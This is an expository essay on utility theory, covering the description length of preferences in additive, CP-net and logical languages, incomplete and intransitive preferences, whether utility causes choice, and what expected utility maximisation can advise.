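Her preferences satisfy preferential independence and contain no cycle. But if we write the first two as inequalities between sums and add them, the terms for 6 hours and 3 stars cancel, leaving an inequality that ranks 8 hours with 2 stars above 4 hours with 4 stars. This contradicts her third preference. A complete list of conditions for finitely many levels has to exclude every contradiction of this kind.

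An additive function can represent preferences over lotteries only under a stronger condition, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa explain in their textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). The preferences must depend only on the probability of each level of each attribute, and not on which levels occur together. Suppose one coin toss gives Ruth either good weather with a good hotel or bad weather with a bad one, and a second gives her either good weather with a bad hotel or bad weather with a good one. Both give her an even chance of good weather and an even chance of a good hotel, so any additive function assigns them the same expected utility. If she mainly wants to avoid a holiday where everything is bad, she will prefer the second toss, and no additive function can represent her preferences over lotteries.

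Lang gives the example of a dinner where the preferred wine depends on the main dish, so the two attributes are not independent. Suppose a guest wants red wine with meat and white wine with fish. An additive function can't represent these preferences, because it gives each wine a single number regardless of the dish, and red would need the higher number with meat but the lower one with fish.

An extra term for the combination solves this. A dinner might get 2 points for meat, −1 for red wine, and another 2 for having both. Meat with red then scores 3, meat with white 2, fish with white 0 and fish with red −1. *Representing Utility Functions via Weighted Goals* (Uckelman, Chevaleyre and colleagues, 2009) calls a utility function k-additive if it is a sum of terms for groups of at most k attributes. With ten yes-or-no attributes there are 1,024 options, but a 2-additive function needs only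 56 numbers, with one for a constant, ten for single attributes and 45 for pairs. Every utility function on these options is k-additive for a large enough k, but if every group has its own term, there are 1,024 numbers again and the function is no shorter than a table.

### Why most rankings have no short utility function

Additive functions are only one way to describe a ranking briefly. To find out how many rankings have any short description, we need a measure that allows every method of description. The description length of an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program, in a fixed language, that produces it. We assume that no program is the beginning of another, so that a computer can tell where each one ends.

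If you write a program by tossing a coin for each bit, a particular program of L bits comes up with probability 1/2ᴸ. No program is the beginning of another, so two programs can't both come up, and the probabilities of all programs add up to at most 1.

There are N! strict rankings of N options, so identifying one takes about log₂(N!) bits. Fewer than one ranking in 2ᵏ can be shortened by more than k bits. A program that does this has fewer than log₂(N!) − k bits, so its probability (2⁻ᴸ for a program of L bits) is greater than 2ᵏ/N!. The probabilities of all programs add up to at most 1, so there are fewer than N!/2ᵏ such programs. With 100 options, log₂(N!) is about 525, and fewer than one ranking in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits.

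This limit applies to utility functions too. Given a list of the options, we can turn a program that computes their utilities into one that prints their ranking by adding a routine that sorts them. We can also turn a program that prints the ranking into a utility function by adding a routine that assigns counts, as for Ruth's four cities. A ranking and its shortest utility function therefore have the same description length, apart from the length of these two routines, which matters for ten options but is negligible for ten million.

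Every complete and transitive ranking of finitely many options has a utility function, but that function need not be short. Most possible rankings look random and can't be described much more briefly than by listing the options in order. Nobody's preferences over ten million holidays look random, though. People want lower prices and better hotels, and a short function can use such regularities. Description length can likewise measure the regularity in a record of behaviour.

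### Short in which language?

Switching programming languages changes description length by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between them. The languages people use to write down preferences are much more limited, and the choice between them can have an enormous effect on length.

Uckelman and colleagues study utility functions described by weighted goals. A goal is a statement about an option's attributes, built with "and", "or" and "not", and an option's utility is the sum of the weights of the goals it satisfies. They measure a description's length by counting each mention of an attribute and adding the bits needed for the weights. Suppose a hotel guest assigns utility 1 to any hotel with at least one of ten amenities and 0 to the rest. With "or", one goal that mentions each amenity once is enough. With "and" alone, the description needs a weight for each of the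 1,023 groups of amenities, such as 1 for a pool, 1 for a gym and -1 for both together. It can't be shortened, because Uckelman and colleagues prove that every utility function has exactly one set of weights in that language.

Coste-Marquis, Lang and colleagues (2004), in *Expressive Power and Succinctness of Propositional Languages for Preference Representation*, compare eight languages based on logic, ignoring differences in length that grow only polynomially with the size of the description. In one language, an option's score is the sum of the penalties for the goals it violates. Ten goals with penalties of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 give each of 1,024 options a different total, which is enough to rank them all. In another language, an option's rank depends only on the most important goal it violates. Ten goals then distinguish at most eleven levels, so strictly ranking the same options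 takes 1,023 goals. None of the eight languages is the most succinct for every preference relation.

A short description may also be slow to use. In one of the eight languages, a user states preferences that hold all else being equal, such as "with fish, I prefer white wine to red". Working out from such statements whether one option ranks above another may require a long chain of intermediate options. This problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with unlimited time and an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input.

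*CP-nets* (2011) describes CP-nets, a restricted version of these statements. For each attribute, a CP-net lists the other attributes that the preference depends on and gives a preference for each combination of their levels. For example, "meat rather than fish", "red wine with meat" and "white wine with fish" rank all four dinners, from best to worst: meat with red, meat with white, fish with white, and fish with red. If each of ten yes-or-no attributes depends on at most two others, a CP-net needs at most 40 statements.

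CP-nets are short partly because they leave some comparisons undecided. Someone who states that he prefers a sea view to none and breakfast to none hasn't said whether he prefers a view without breakfast to breakfast without a view. Coste-Marquis and colleagues point out that CP-nets can't express every transitive preference relation, and they leave open how the length of CP-nets compares with that of the eight languages. *UCP-Networks* (Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman, 2013) adds numbers to the structure of a CP-net, so that the utility function is a sum of terms that each depend on one attribute and the attributes that influence it. If nine of the ten holiday attributes each depended on one other, this would take 5 + 9 × 25 = 230 numbers, which is more than the 50 an additive function needs but far fewer than the 9,765,625 needed to give every combination its own number.

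In *Definable preferences*, Ariel Rubinstein calls a preference relation definable in a language if some formula in that language is true of exactly the pairs that satisfy the relation. He thinks it natural to require that preferences in economic models be definable, because people often explain their choices to themselves, and a family or a firm has to communicate its decision rule to its members. The rules "as many guns as possible, and only then food" and "35 percent of my income on food and the rest on guns" are both easy to say, and a standard utility function generates the second. The textbook function log(x₁ + 1) × x₂ also has a short formula, but no everyday rule corresponds to it.

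Suppose a buyer compares cars by price, safety and a consumer rating, and her language contains only "and", "or", "not" and statements about how one car compares with another on each criterion. She can state the rule "prefer the car that wins on most criteria", but it can produce a cycle. If the criteria rank three cars ABC, BCA and CAB, A beats B on two of them, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Rubinstein shows that, of the rules she can state, only lexicographic ones, like Ruth's rule for sunshine and hotels, give a complete and transitive ranking however the criteria order the cars.

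A lexicographic rule for ten attributes takes only 32 bits to state, 22 for the order of the attributes and ten for whether more or less of each is better. If each attribute has five levels, an additive utility function can represent the rule. The last attribute's levels are worth 0 to 4, and each earlier attribute's levels are worth five times as much as those of the next. The rule is just as short when the attributes vary continuously, but then no utility function can represent it.

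Rubinstein's other example is an employer who compares candidates by their past employers, without knowing anything about those firms. If she can only say whether two entries on a candidate's list are the same, any consistent ranking can depend only on the pattern of job changes. With 100 firms and one firm a year, there are 100 million possible four-year histories but only 15 patterns.

### Choices that no single ranking fits

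Ten options form 1,023 menus, and recording an arbitrary choice from each takes about 2,290 bits. If a person always chooses the highest-ranked option on the menu, a strict ranking of the ten options records all her choices in 22 bits. Such a ranking exists if and only if, whenever she chooses an option from a menu, she still chooses it after any of the other options are removed.

In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (2002), Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler ask how many rankings are needed when choices break this condition. A set of rankings fits if every choice is the best option on its menu according to at least one of them. One of their examples, from Luce and Raiffa, is a diner who chooses chicken from a menu of chicken and steak, but steak when the menu also has frogs' legs. Two rankings fit his choices. He might use one when frogs' legs are on the menu, perhaps because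 they suggest a good kitchen, and the other when they aren't.

N − 1 rankings are always enough to explain a person's choices from menus of up to N options. Take an option b that she doesn't choose from the full menu, and for each other option a, write a ranking with a first and b second. If she chooses a from some menu, the ranking that starts with a fits. If she chooses b, the menu must lack some option x, and the ranking that starts with x fits because b is the best option left. Kalai and colleagues prove that as N grows, the share of choice patterns that need fewer rankings tends to zero.

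They then calculate the number of rankings needed for two simple rules. Always choosing the second-cheapest of N wines requires log₂ N rankings, rounded up, which is 4 for ten wines and 7 for a hundred. Always choosing the middle of N candidates on a left-right scale requires more than N − 6√N rankings and at most N − √N + 1, so between 41 and 91 for a hundred candidates. Either rule can be stated with one ranking and a few words, so the number of rankings is a poor measure of description length.

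It is also incomplete, because rankings alone don't show which one applies to which menu. If N rankings each have a different option at the top, they are compatible with every pattern of choices. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation of the diner is appealing partly because it is easy to say when each ranking applies. *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* instead combines several utility functions into one choice, using a method that may depend on the menu. If changing the scale of the utilities doesn't affect the result, five functions for each "mistake" are generally enough.

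### Preferences with gaps

Transitivity shortens the description much less when preferences are incomplete. For example, 100 options might fall into two groups of 50, with no ranking within either group. For each of the 2,500 pairs with one option from each group, either the option in the first group is better or the pair is unranked. Every combination of these choices is transitive, since no option is both better than one and worse than another. There are at least 2²⁵⁰⁰ such preference relations, so telling them apart takes at least 2,500 bits, compared with 525 for a complete ranking.

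A single utility function can only represent complete preferences, so incomplete preferences are usually represented by a set of utility functions, with x ≽ y exactly when every function in the set gives x at least as high a number as y. Suppose Ruth ranks one holiday at least as high as another exactly when it has at least as many hours of sunshine and at least as many hotel stars. Two functions, hours of sunshine and number of stars, represent her preferences. She doesn't rank a holiday with 8 hours and 2 stars against one with 5 hours and 4 stars, because the two functions order them differently.

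Adding the two numbers would give a single function that respects all her preferences, with a higher number for any holiday she strictly prefers to another. But the 8-hour holiday would score 10 and the 5-hour one 9, although she hasn't ranked them. *Characterization of the existence of semicontinuous Richter-Peleg multi-utility representations* (2020) calls such a function a Richter-Peleg utility, and contrasts it with a set of functions that fully characterises the preferences. Aryal (2025) writes in *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* that every incomplete preference has at least one utility function that represents it, but for finitely many options this is true only in the Richter-Peleg sense.

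The order dimension of preferences over a finite set of options is the smallest number of utility functions that can represent them. Ten options never need more than five functions, but some incomplete preferences need all five. Five strict rankings of ten options take about 109 bits. Recording the answer for each of the 45 pairs takes only 90 bits, even with four possible answers (the first option is preferred, the second is preferred, they tie, or they are unranked). A set of utility functions can therefore be longer than a direct list of the preferences it represents.

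Aryal proposes a way to describe all the suitable utility functions at once. He treats moves between options as quantities that can be added, so moving from Dublin to Bangkok and then to Cardiff equals moving from Dublin to Cardiff. A utility function is suitable if it gives a non-negative value to every move the person considers an improvement. For finitely many options, x ≽ y holds exactly when every suitable function ranks x at least as high as y. The suitable functions form a cone with flat sides, which a finite list of inequalities describes. This helps with calculation but saves little space, because each inequality restates one of the preferences. The construction also starts by adding every preference that transitivity implies, so it turns a cycle into a tie.

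A set of utility functions can be a very short description of preferences over lotteries. Suppose Ruth is sure that Bangkok's utility is between 0.6 and 0.8 but can't be more precise. She prefers Bangkok to a ticket with a 0.5 chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam, but has no preference between Bangkok and a ticket with a 0.7 chance. Two functions, one giving Bangkok 0.6 and the other 0.8, represent all her preferences. Any value in between is an average of these two, so whenever both functions rank one lottery above another, a function with that value does too. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) uses this model, which Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok introduced in 2004, and describes a person as reserving judgement when her functions rank two options differently. If the set contains only one function, the model is ordinary expected utility.

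When the set of options is infinite, there may be no limit to how many utility functions are needed to represent incomplete preferences. *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024) proves that for any uncountable size, some incomplete preferences can't be represented by a set of functions of that size, even though a single function assigns a higher value to the preferred option in every strict preference.

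*Partial representations of orderings* (2024) explains that no set of utility functions can represent intransitive preferences, because if every function ranks x at least as high as y and y at least as high as z, every function also ranks x at least as high as z. The preferences in Fishburn's example about allocating roughly $1,000 are intransitive. Nishimura and Ok represent intransitive preferences with something more complicated, a collection of sets of functions, in which x ≽ y if every function in at least one of the sets ranks x at least as high as y. This works for any preference relation in which each option ranks at least as high as itself, but *Partial representations of orderings* objects that it takes a lot of information.

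## Does an agent choose an option because its utility is higher?

We can write down a utility function only once we know the preferences it describes. Ruth's utilities are 0.75 for Bangkok and 0.1 for Dublin because of what she told us about tickets to Cardiff. When we construct utilities from preferences in this way, Bangkok has the higher utility because Ruth prefers it to Dublin. In their textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957), Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa listed the reverse explanation, that a person chooses an option because its utility is higher, among the common fallacies about utility.

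The game theorist Ken Binmore calls the mistake the causal utility fallacy. *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory* (Lehtinen, 2011) quotes his account of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which Adam and Eve each play Dove or Hawk without knowing what the other will do. Adam's utility comes first in each cell.

| | Eve plays Dove | Eve plays Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Adam plays Dove | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
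| Adam plays Hawk | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Binmore assigns Adam's utilities by asking what Adam would do if he knew Eve's move. If Adam would play Hawk against Dove, we give that outcome a larger number (4) than the one where both play Dove (3). If he would also play Hawk against Hawk, we give that outcome a larger number (2) than the one where he plays Dove against Hawk (1). Binmore concludes that it is "nonsense to say" that Adam chooses Hawk "because its utility is greater", since we made the utility greater only because we knew what Adam would choose.

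Lehtinen agrees that utility doesn't give Adam a reason to do anything, but thinks Binmore ties the numbers too closely to choices. The table ranks both playing Dove (3) above both playing Hawk (2), yet neither player can choose between those two outcomes. An observer would see only the moves Adam and Eve make. The numbers must therefore represent preferences that we know about, or assume, in some other way. Lehtinen also finds the forbidden sentence harmless if it is shorthand for "Adam chooses this outcome because he prefers it". This leaves Binmore right about the number, but doesn't settle whether the preference behind it causes the choice.

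### Why the mistake is tempting

*Consequentialism and Preference Formation in Economics and Game Theory* (2006) describes how students tend to read expected utility when they first meet it. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing otherwise. A student who knows the utilities of $100 and $0 can calculate the utility of the ticket:

U(ticket) = ½U($100) + ½U($0)

We calculate the utility of the gamble from the utilities of its prizes. This calculation seems to explain how the person came to value the gamble as she does.

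We work out an agent's utilities from her preferences. If she prefers more money, we can set U($0) = 0 and U($100) = 1. A ticket with an even chance of $100 or nothing then has a utility of ½, whatever else she prefers. The ½ only becomes informative when we compare the ticket with something else, such as $40 in cash. If she is indifferent between the two, then U($40) is also ½. When we later calculate that the ticket and the $40 have equal utility, we are only restating her indifference.

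We can also use utilities to work out preferences we never asked about. This doesn't show that utility causes choices, though it makes that reading more tempting. We never asked Ruth to compare an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam with an even chance of Bangkok or Dublin, but her answers about tickets determined her preference, just as two angles of a triangle determine the third without causing it.

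Ruth may have formed her view of the gamble by thinking about the cities and how likely each one was, in which case her liking for the cities helped cause that view. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem also applies to someone who reacts to gambles by habit and never thinks about the prizes separately, as long as her preferences satisfy the axioms.

### The man who minimises his own happiness

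Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, imagine a man who always chooses the option that scores lowest on an "ultimate happiness measure" of his desires. He may have a mental problem, or he may be following a rule of thumb unrelated to what he wants, but his choices are consistent. If four meals would give him happiness of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the utilities −1, −2, −3 and −4 represent his choices, because he always takes the available meal with the highest utility. But saying that a meal has the highest utility doesn't explain why he chose it.

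Rubinstein and Salant distinguish a person's behavioural preferences, the ranking that fits his choices, from his mental preferences, which are his attitudes to the options. Standard economics assumes that these are the same. For example, someone gets the files of two candidates, A and B, in alphabetical order and chooses A without reading either file. An observer would infer that he prefers A to B, but he prefers whichever file is on top.

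These cases count against the causal reading only for a utility function that we infer from behaviour. If we asked the unhappy man how he feels about the meals, his answers would give us the opposite ranking. Rubinstein and Salant argue that economists still need mental preferences to judge whether people are better off, even in simple games. Suppose each of two players likes it best when both play *a*, next best when both play *b*, and least when they play different moves. A player's choices can show that he would rather match the other player, but not that he prefers both playing *a* to both playing *b*, because he controls only his own move.

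### The same preferences from different numbers

Even if Ruth's preferences reflect her attitudes, we can't conclude that she has probabilities and utilities in her head and multiplies them together. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, pointed out that preferences that fit expected utility also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. We can rule out those degrees of belief only by assuming the expected utility framework.

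Suppose that Ruth's preferences fit a probability of 0.4 for rain on Saturday, together with her usual utilities for the four cities. She can choose between two offers:

- Offer A sends her to Cardiff if it rains and to Dublin if it is dry.
- Offer B sends her to Amsterdam if it rains and to Bangkok if it is dry.

Offer A has an expected utility of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46, and offer B has 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, so she prefers A.

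Zynda's alternative replaces each probability p with 9p + 1. Her degree of belief is then 4.6 for rain and 6.4 for dry weather. These can't be probabilities, because a certainty gets 10, an impossibility gets 1, and the numbers for rain and dry weather add up to 11 rather than 10. But we can also change the rule for combining them with the utilities. For each kind of weather, we multiply the utility by the degree of belief and subtract the utility, and then we add the results. Offer A comes to (4.6 − 1) + (0.64 − 0.1) = 4.14 and offer B to 4.05. Every offer's total is nine times its expected utility, so the ranking never changes.

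Elliott's *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* extends the argument to five alternatives, including Zynda's. The table applies three of them to Ruth's offers.

| | Rain | Dry | Offer A | Offer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Zynda's version | 4.6 | 6.4 | 4.14 | 4.05 |
| Powers of ten | 2.51 | 3.98 | 2.88 | 2.82 |
| Even odds, with utilities that depend on the weather | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

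The third row replaces p with 10 to the power p. We then raise each degree of belief to the power of the utility and multiply the results, instead of multiplying by the utilities and adding. In the last row, Ruth thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely, but each city has 0.8 times its usual utility for her in the rain and 1.2 times in dry weather.

Elliott thinks Zynda's version and the powers of ten describe the same beliefs in Ruth's mind as the ordinary probabilities do, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperature. We can represent the same belief by 0.4 or 4.6, if we adjust the rule to match, because beliefs aren't themselves numbers. On this view, Zynda's example is weak evidence for a different account of Ruth's psychology.

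The last row is much stronger evidence. A woman who thinks rain has a 0.4 chance has a different mind from one who gives it an even chance but cares less about where she goes when it rains. Another of Elliott's alternatives also describes a different mind. It changes the strengths of her beliefs while keeping their order, and adds an attitude to risk that exactly cancels the change. All of these women would make the same choices, so we can't tell from the choices which of them Ruth is. We could ask her how likely she thinks rain is, but her answer helps only if beliefs are something more than a pattern in her choices.

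### Formalism, constructivism and realism

Whether it is a mistake to say that an agent chooses an option "because its utility is higher" depends on what utility is. Buchak separates two disagreements about this. In the first, constructivists think that preferences define utility, while non-constructivist realists think that utility exists independently of preferences, which only help us discover it. In the second, formalists and psychological realists disagree about whether utility is anything in the mind.

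Anyone who thinks utility exists independently of preferences also thinks it is something psychological, so the two disagreements leave three positions.

| | Preferences define utility | Utility is in the mind | "She prefers Bangkok because its utility is higher" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formalism | yes | no | a mistake, or a roundabout way to state her preference |
| Functionalism | at least partly | yes | depends on how far utility is separate from preference |
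| Non-constructivist realism | no | yes | may be true |

Functionalists identify a mental state at least partly by what it does. They can be constructivists and still think that utility is real, because they take utility to be whatever plays a certain part in a person's preferences.

Luce and Raiffa's warning is clearly right for numbers that we assign to fit preferences. It doesn't refute someone who uses "utility" to mean strength of desire and claims that strong desires cause preferences. That psychological claim could be true, because a desire can have effects even if the number that measures it has none.

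Most decision theorists nevertheless start from preferences. Easwaran writes in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* that on the orthodox view, which Savage shared, preferences between acts with uncertain outcomes are the fundamental concept. He develops an alternative but doesn't claim that his argument is sufficient to reject the orthodox view.

### Do preferences explain choices?

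The philosopher Daniel Hausman thinks that preferences are mental states that explain what people choose. Thoma's *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2021) describes his view that to prefer one option to another is to judge it better after taking every relevant consideration into account. People make such judgements about many things they will never get to choose. Hausman gives the example of a man who prefers that no hurricane strike Puerto Rico, in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* (2023).

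People's choices can also differ from their preferences when they are wrong about their options. Guala's *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental* gives the example of two men with opposite preferences who both go to Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it better than Pizza Vesuvio, while Tony likes Pizza Vesuvio better but believes it is closed. An economist could take each man's beliefs into account when inferring his preferences from his choice, but to infer those beliefs from his behaviour, she must already know his preferences.

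Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, compare preferences to electrons because neither can be observed directly. When Franz leaves his office to buy a cappuccino, we explain this by his preference for coffee and his belief that Starbucks has some. On their view, the preference ordering and the probabilities in an economist's model represent real states of Franz's mind. They argue against the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who defended "mindless economics" in 2008. Gul and Pesendorfer hold that only choices should count as evidence for an economic theory, and that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory.

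Dietrich and List reply that this confuses a theory's evidence with its subject. Archaeologists dig up broken pots, but their theories are about how people lived. There is also no reason why the evidence should be limited to choices for ever, since economists could use what people report or how their bodies react. Such evidence might tell us whether Ruth thinks rain has a 0.4 chance or an even one. Dietrich and List don't want to replace preferences with brain processes, though. They think that preferences explain choices at their own level, as mental states. (Samir Okasha agrees with them about explanation but prefers the behavioural reading when the theory gives advice.)

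This is a good argument against reducing preferences to choices. It is less convincing when applied to particular utility numbers, because Bangkok's utility differs depending on whether it is inferred from Ruth's gambles or from her reported feelings.

Thoma accepts that people act on desires and beliefs, but she doesn't think the preferences in decision theory are among them. She drinks from the mug in front of her because she wants coffee and believes there is coffee in it. That desire is simple, but a preference in a decision model has to take in everything that could affect the choice. It would be about something like drinking coffee in the morning, on a day when she isn't running late, with enough left for her flatmate. It is hard to believe that people have a separate attitude to each such combination, and we don't need one to explain why she drank the coffee.

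Thoma therefore sides with the economists who read preferences as a summary of what someone does or would choose. We can then look for the simpler desires that would produce those choices. One advantage of her reading is that the same theory applies to habitual choices and to the choices of rats and pigeons, without assuming anything about how people or animals think.

Schwarz points out in *Objects of revealed preference* that even a summary of choices has to describe the options somehow. Suppose you take an apple and leave a banana. You may prefer apples, or you may have wanted to leave the banana for someone else, or you may like to take whatever is on the left. If we describe each option with every detail you might care about, no option ever comes up twice, and we can't infer anything about your next choice. Economists usually avoid this by assuming that people care only about the goods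 they get, but Schwarz complains that the resulting utility functions often misrepresent what people value.

Thoma requires the description of the options to fit what the person believes about them. Schwarz objects with the case of someone who knows that one cup contains water and the other petrol, but is wrong about which is which and picks up the petrol. "A cup of water or a cup of petrol" seems to fit her beliefs about what is on offer, but she doesn't prefer petrol. It would be better to describe her as taking, say, the cup on the left, and to work out what this leads to in each situation she thinks possible. This brings her degrees of belief back into the theory. Thoma can accept this, because she allows beliefs into the description of the options, but her theory is then less purely behavioural than its label suggests.

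Guala rejects both readings. He thinks preferences are dispositions to choose in certain ways given certain beliefs, and that very different things can produce the same disposition. A person's preferences may form a cycle because of how she compares options, and a committee's because of how it reaches decisions, although a committee has no mind of its own. Guala compares preference to the concept of force in physics, which covers both gravity and electromagnetism. On his account, we can explain Tony's choice by his preference and his belief, and leave it to psychologists to explain why he has that preference. Dietrich and List would call the same disposition a mental state because of the part it plays in motivating Tony. Guala thinks economists have been arguing about how much psychology the theory of choice needs, and that so thin a notion of the mental misses this question.

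### Must an agent be able to calculate its utility?

None of these views requires Ruth to know her utilities. But an agent that literally chooses an option because its utility is higher must have some way to find out that utility. Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, examines a theory of this kind, which he calls reductive utility. It assumes that a world is a complete physical description of the universe, that a utility function gives each world a number, and that a computer program could calculate this number to any desired precision. One argument for the last assumption is that an agent couldn't use a function it couldn't compute.

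The assumption rules out some preferences that are easy to state. Suppose an agent gets 10 units of utility if it ever presses a certain button and −10 if it never does. We can describe a world by a string of digits, one for each day, with a 1 on the day the agent presses the button and 0 on all the others. A program could read the string until it found a 1 and then print 10. But if the agent never presses the button, the program reads zeros forever and can't stop to print −10, because the next digit might be a 1.

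The same problem affects every utility function whose value can jump because of events arbitrarily far in the future. A program that stops has read only finitely many digits, so the digits it hasn't read must not be able to change the answer by more than the permitted error. The preferences about the button don't meet this condition, although they fit in one sentence and a utility function with two values represents them.

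Demski also objects to starting from physical worlds. People care about things like beauty and consciousness, not the positions of particles. A utility function that takes a complete list of particles as its input has to include a method for finding the beauty in the list.

Demski shows how to avoid these assumptions with a theory due to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. (His own position rests more on logical induction, which lets an agent update its expectations in any way that doesn't make them too easy to exploit with bets.) Savage had kept acts, states of the world and outcomes separate. Jeffrey gave probabilities and utilities to the same things, propositions, and suggested that we think of a proposition's utility as how welcome the news would be that it is true. If X and Y can't both be true, and at least one of them has a positive probability, then

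U(X or Y) = (P(X)U(X) + P(Y)U(Y)) / (P(X) + P(Y))

Suppose Ruth gives utility 2 to a friend visiting in the rain and 6 to a friend visiting on a dry day, and thinks a visit is three times as likely to be on a dry day as in the rain. The news that her friend will visit then has utility ¼ × 2 + ¾ × 6 = 5. She could divide a visit on a dry day further, according to whether the friend brings his dog, and the utilities of the two parts, weighted by their probabilities, would have to average 6. She never has to reach a description of the whole world. Bolker's axioms assume that every possibility can be divided again, so there is no such final description.

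Bolker proved a representation theorem for this theory too, although preferences determine the two functions less precisely than in Savage's theorem. Jeffrey's way of valuing acts as news also faces a well-known objection. Suppose you can take either a closed box alone or both it and a second box that holds a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if he expected you to take only that box, and nothing if he expected you to take both. Taking only the closed box is excellent news, so Jeffrey's theory recommends it. Critics reply that the million is already there or not, so taking both boxes would leave you a thousand dollars better off either way. Allan Gibbard and William Harper therefore proposed using the probability that an act *would* lead to each result, instead of the probability of the result given the act.

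In the Jeffrey-Bolker theory, an agent can evaluate the news about the button without examining an infinite string. It only needs a probability that it will ever press the button, which it updates as the days pass. For example, it might start with a ¾ probability of pressing the button at some point, with half of that probability assigned to the first day, half of the remainder to the second, and so on.

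| Days without a press | Chance that it ever presses the button | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/4 | 5 |
| 1 | 3/5 | 2 |
| 2 | 3/7 | −1.4 |
| 3 | 3/11 | −4.5 |

All these numbers are easy to compute, even though no program can compute the utility of a complete world. Demski adds that such an agent would press the button immediately.

A reviewer of the essay doubts that this works in general. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random and presses the button on day n if the program stops after n steps. We can compute the probability of a press on any given day. But the probability that the button is ever pressed is the probability that a random program stops, which no program can compute. The reviewer also asks whether we need uncomputable utilities at all, when the theory of computable ones is still far from complete.

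Demski has another reason besides the button. He finds it hard to believe that humans have a utility function, even approximately. He finds it much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions, and thinks something like this could be true even of their neurons, although he doesn't expect those expectations to obey the Jeffrey-Bolker axioms.

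## Can a utility function tell its owner what to choose?

Demski doubts that people have utility functions, even approximately. If he is right, few of us could follow advice to maximise ours. But even if Ruth has a utility function that fits her preferences perfectly, it is unclear what she would gain from a rule to choose the option with the highest expected utility.

Say she has won a competition and can take one of three tickets:

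- The sure ticket sends her to Bangkok.
- The mixed ticket gives her a 50% chance of Bangkok, a 35% chance of Cardiff and a 15% chance of Amsterdam.
- The gamble gives her a 60% chance of Cardiff and a 40% chance of Amsterdam.

Ruth ranks the sure ticket first, then the mixed ticket, then the gamble. To get utilities from this ranking, let Cardiff have utility 1 and Amsterdam 0, as before, and let Bangkok have utility b. The sure ticket then has an expected utility of b, the mixed ticket 0.5b + 0.35, and the gamble 0.6. Ruth prefers the sure ticket to the mixed one, so b must be greater than 0.5b + 0.35, which means it must be greater than 0.7. Her earlier figure of 0.75 meets this condition. With that figure, the sure ticket scores 0.75, the mixed ticket 0.725 and the gamble 0.6, so the rule selects the sure ticket, which she had already put first.

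If she had ranked the tickets differently, we would have given Bangkok a different number.

| Her ranking | Utility of Bangkok | Sure ticket | Mixed ticket | Gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sure, mixed, gamble | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.725 | 0.6 |
| mixed, sure, gamble | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.675 | 0.6 |
| mixed, gamble, sure | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.625 | 0.6 |
| gamble, mixed, sure | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.6 |

In every row the rule recommends the ticket at the top of her list, because we picked the number to make it do so. The rule does tell her to take the ticket she prefers, which may help if she feels tempted to do otherwise, but she doesn't need any arithmetic for that. (The numbers can do more for someone who has ranked only simple lotteries and now faces a complicated one.)

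The table leaves out two rankings because no value of b fits them. One is sure, gamble, mixed. The mixed ticket amounts to a coin toss between Bangkok and a 70% chance of Cardiff. If Ruth prefers Bangkok to the gamble, both results of the toss are better than the gamble, so by the independence axiom the mixed ticket must be better too. If she still ranks it last, she has no utility function. In her survey *Decision Theory*, Thoma concludes more generally that if utility is only a construction from preferences, people who satisfy the axioms need only act on the preferences they have, while people who violate them have nothing to maximise.

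The philosopher Martin Peterson calls decision theories of this kind indirect. They derive a person's utilities from her preferences among risky acts, so she must already have the preferences she might want advice about. A direct theory starts from the probabilities and utilities of outcomes and derives preferences among acts from them. Bernoulli's advice to Caius about insuring his cargo was direct, since Bernoulli never asked what Caius preferred.

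### Two readings of the rule

Buchak points out that "Maximise expected utility" is ambiguous. The narrow reading is "Given your utility function, maximize its expectation". The wide reading is "Be such that there is a utility function whose expectation you maximize", and only this reading is equivalent to a demand to satisfy the axioms.

Suppose that utility is strength of desire, and that Ruth's desire for Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from her desire for Amsterdam to her desire for Cardiff. Yet she ranks the gamble first, the mixed ticket second and the sure ticket last. She satisfies every axiom, and a utility of 0.4 for Bangkok fits her ranking, so she obeys the wide norm. But she violates the narrow norm, because her own utility of 0.75 puts the sure ticket first. An argument for the axioms can't show that she has done anything wrong. Buchak notes that anyone who thinks utility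 exists independently of preferences needs a further principle to connect a person's own utilities with the ones the theorem supplies.

The two norms also have different requirements for someone who has already broken an axiom, as Ruth has when she ranks the tickets sure, gamble, mixed. The wide norm requires her to change her preferences until some utility function fits them. All four rankings in the table meet this requirement, and each of the three tickets comes first in at least one of them, so she still doesn't know which to take. Buchak compares the axioms to logic, which can show that a person's beliefs are inconsistent without showing which of them is false.

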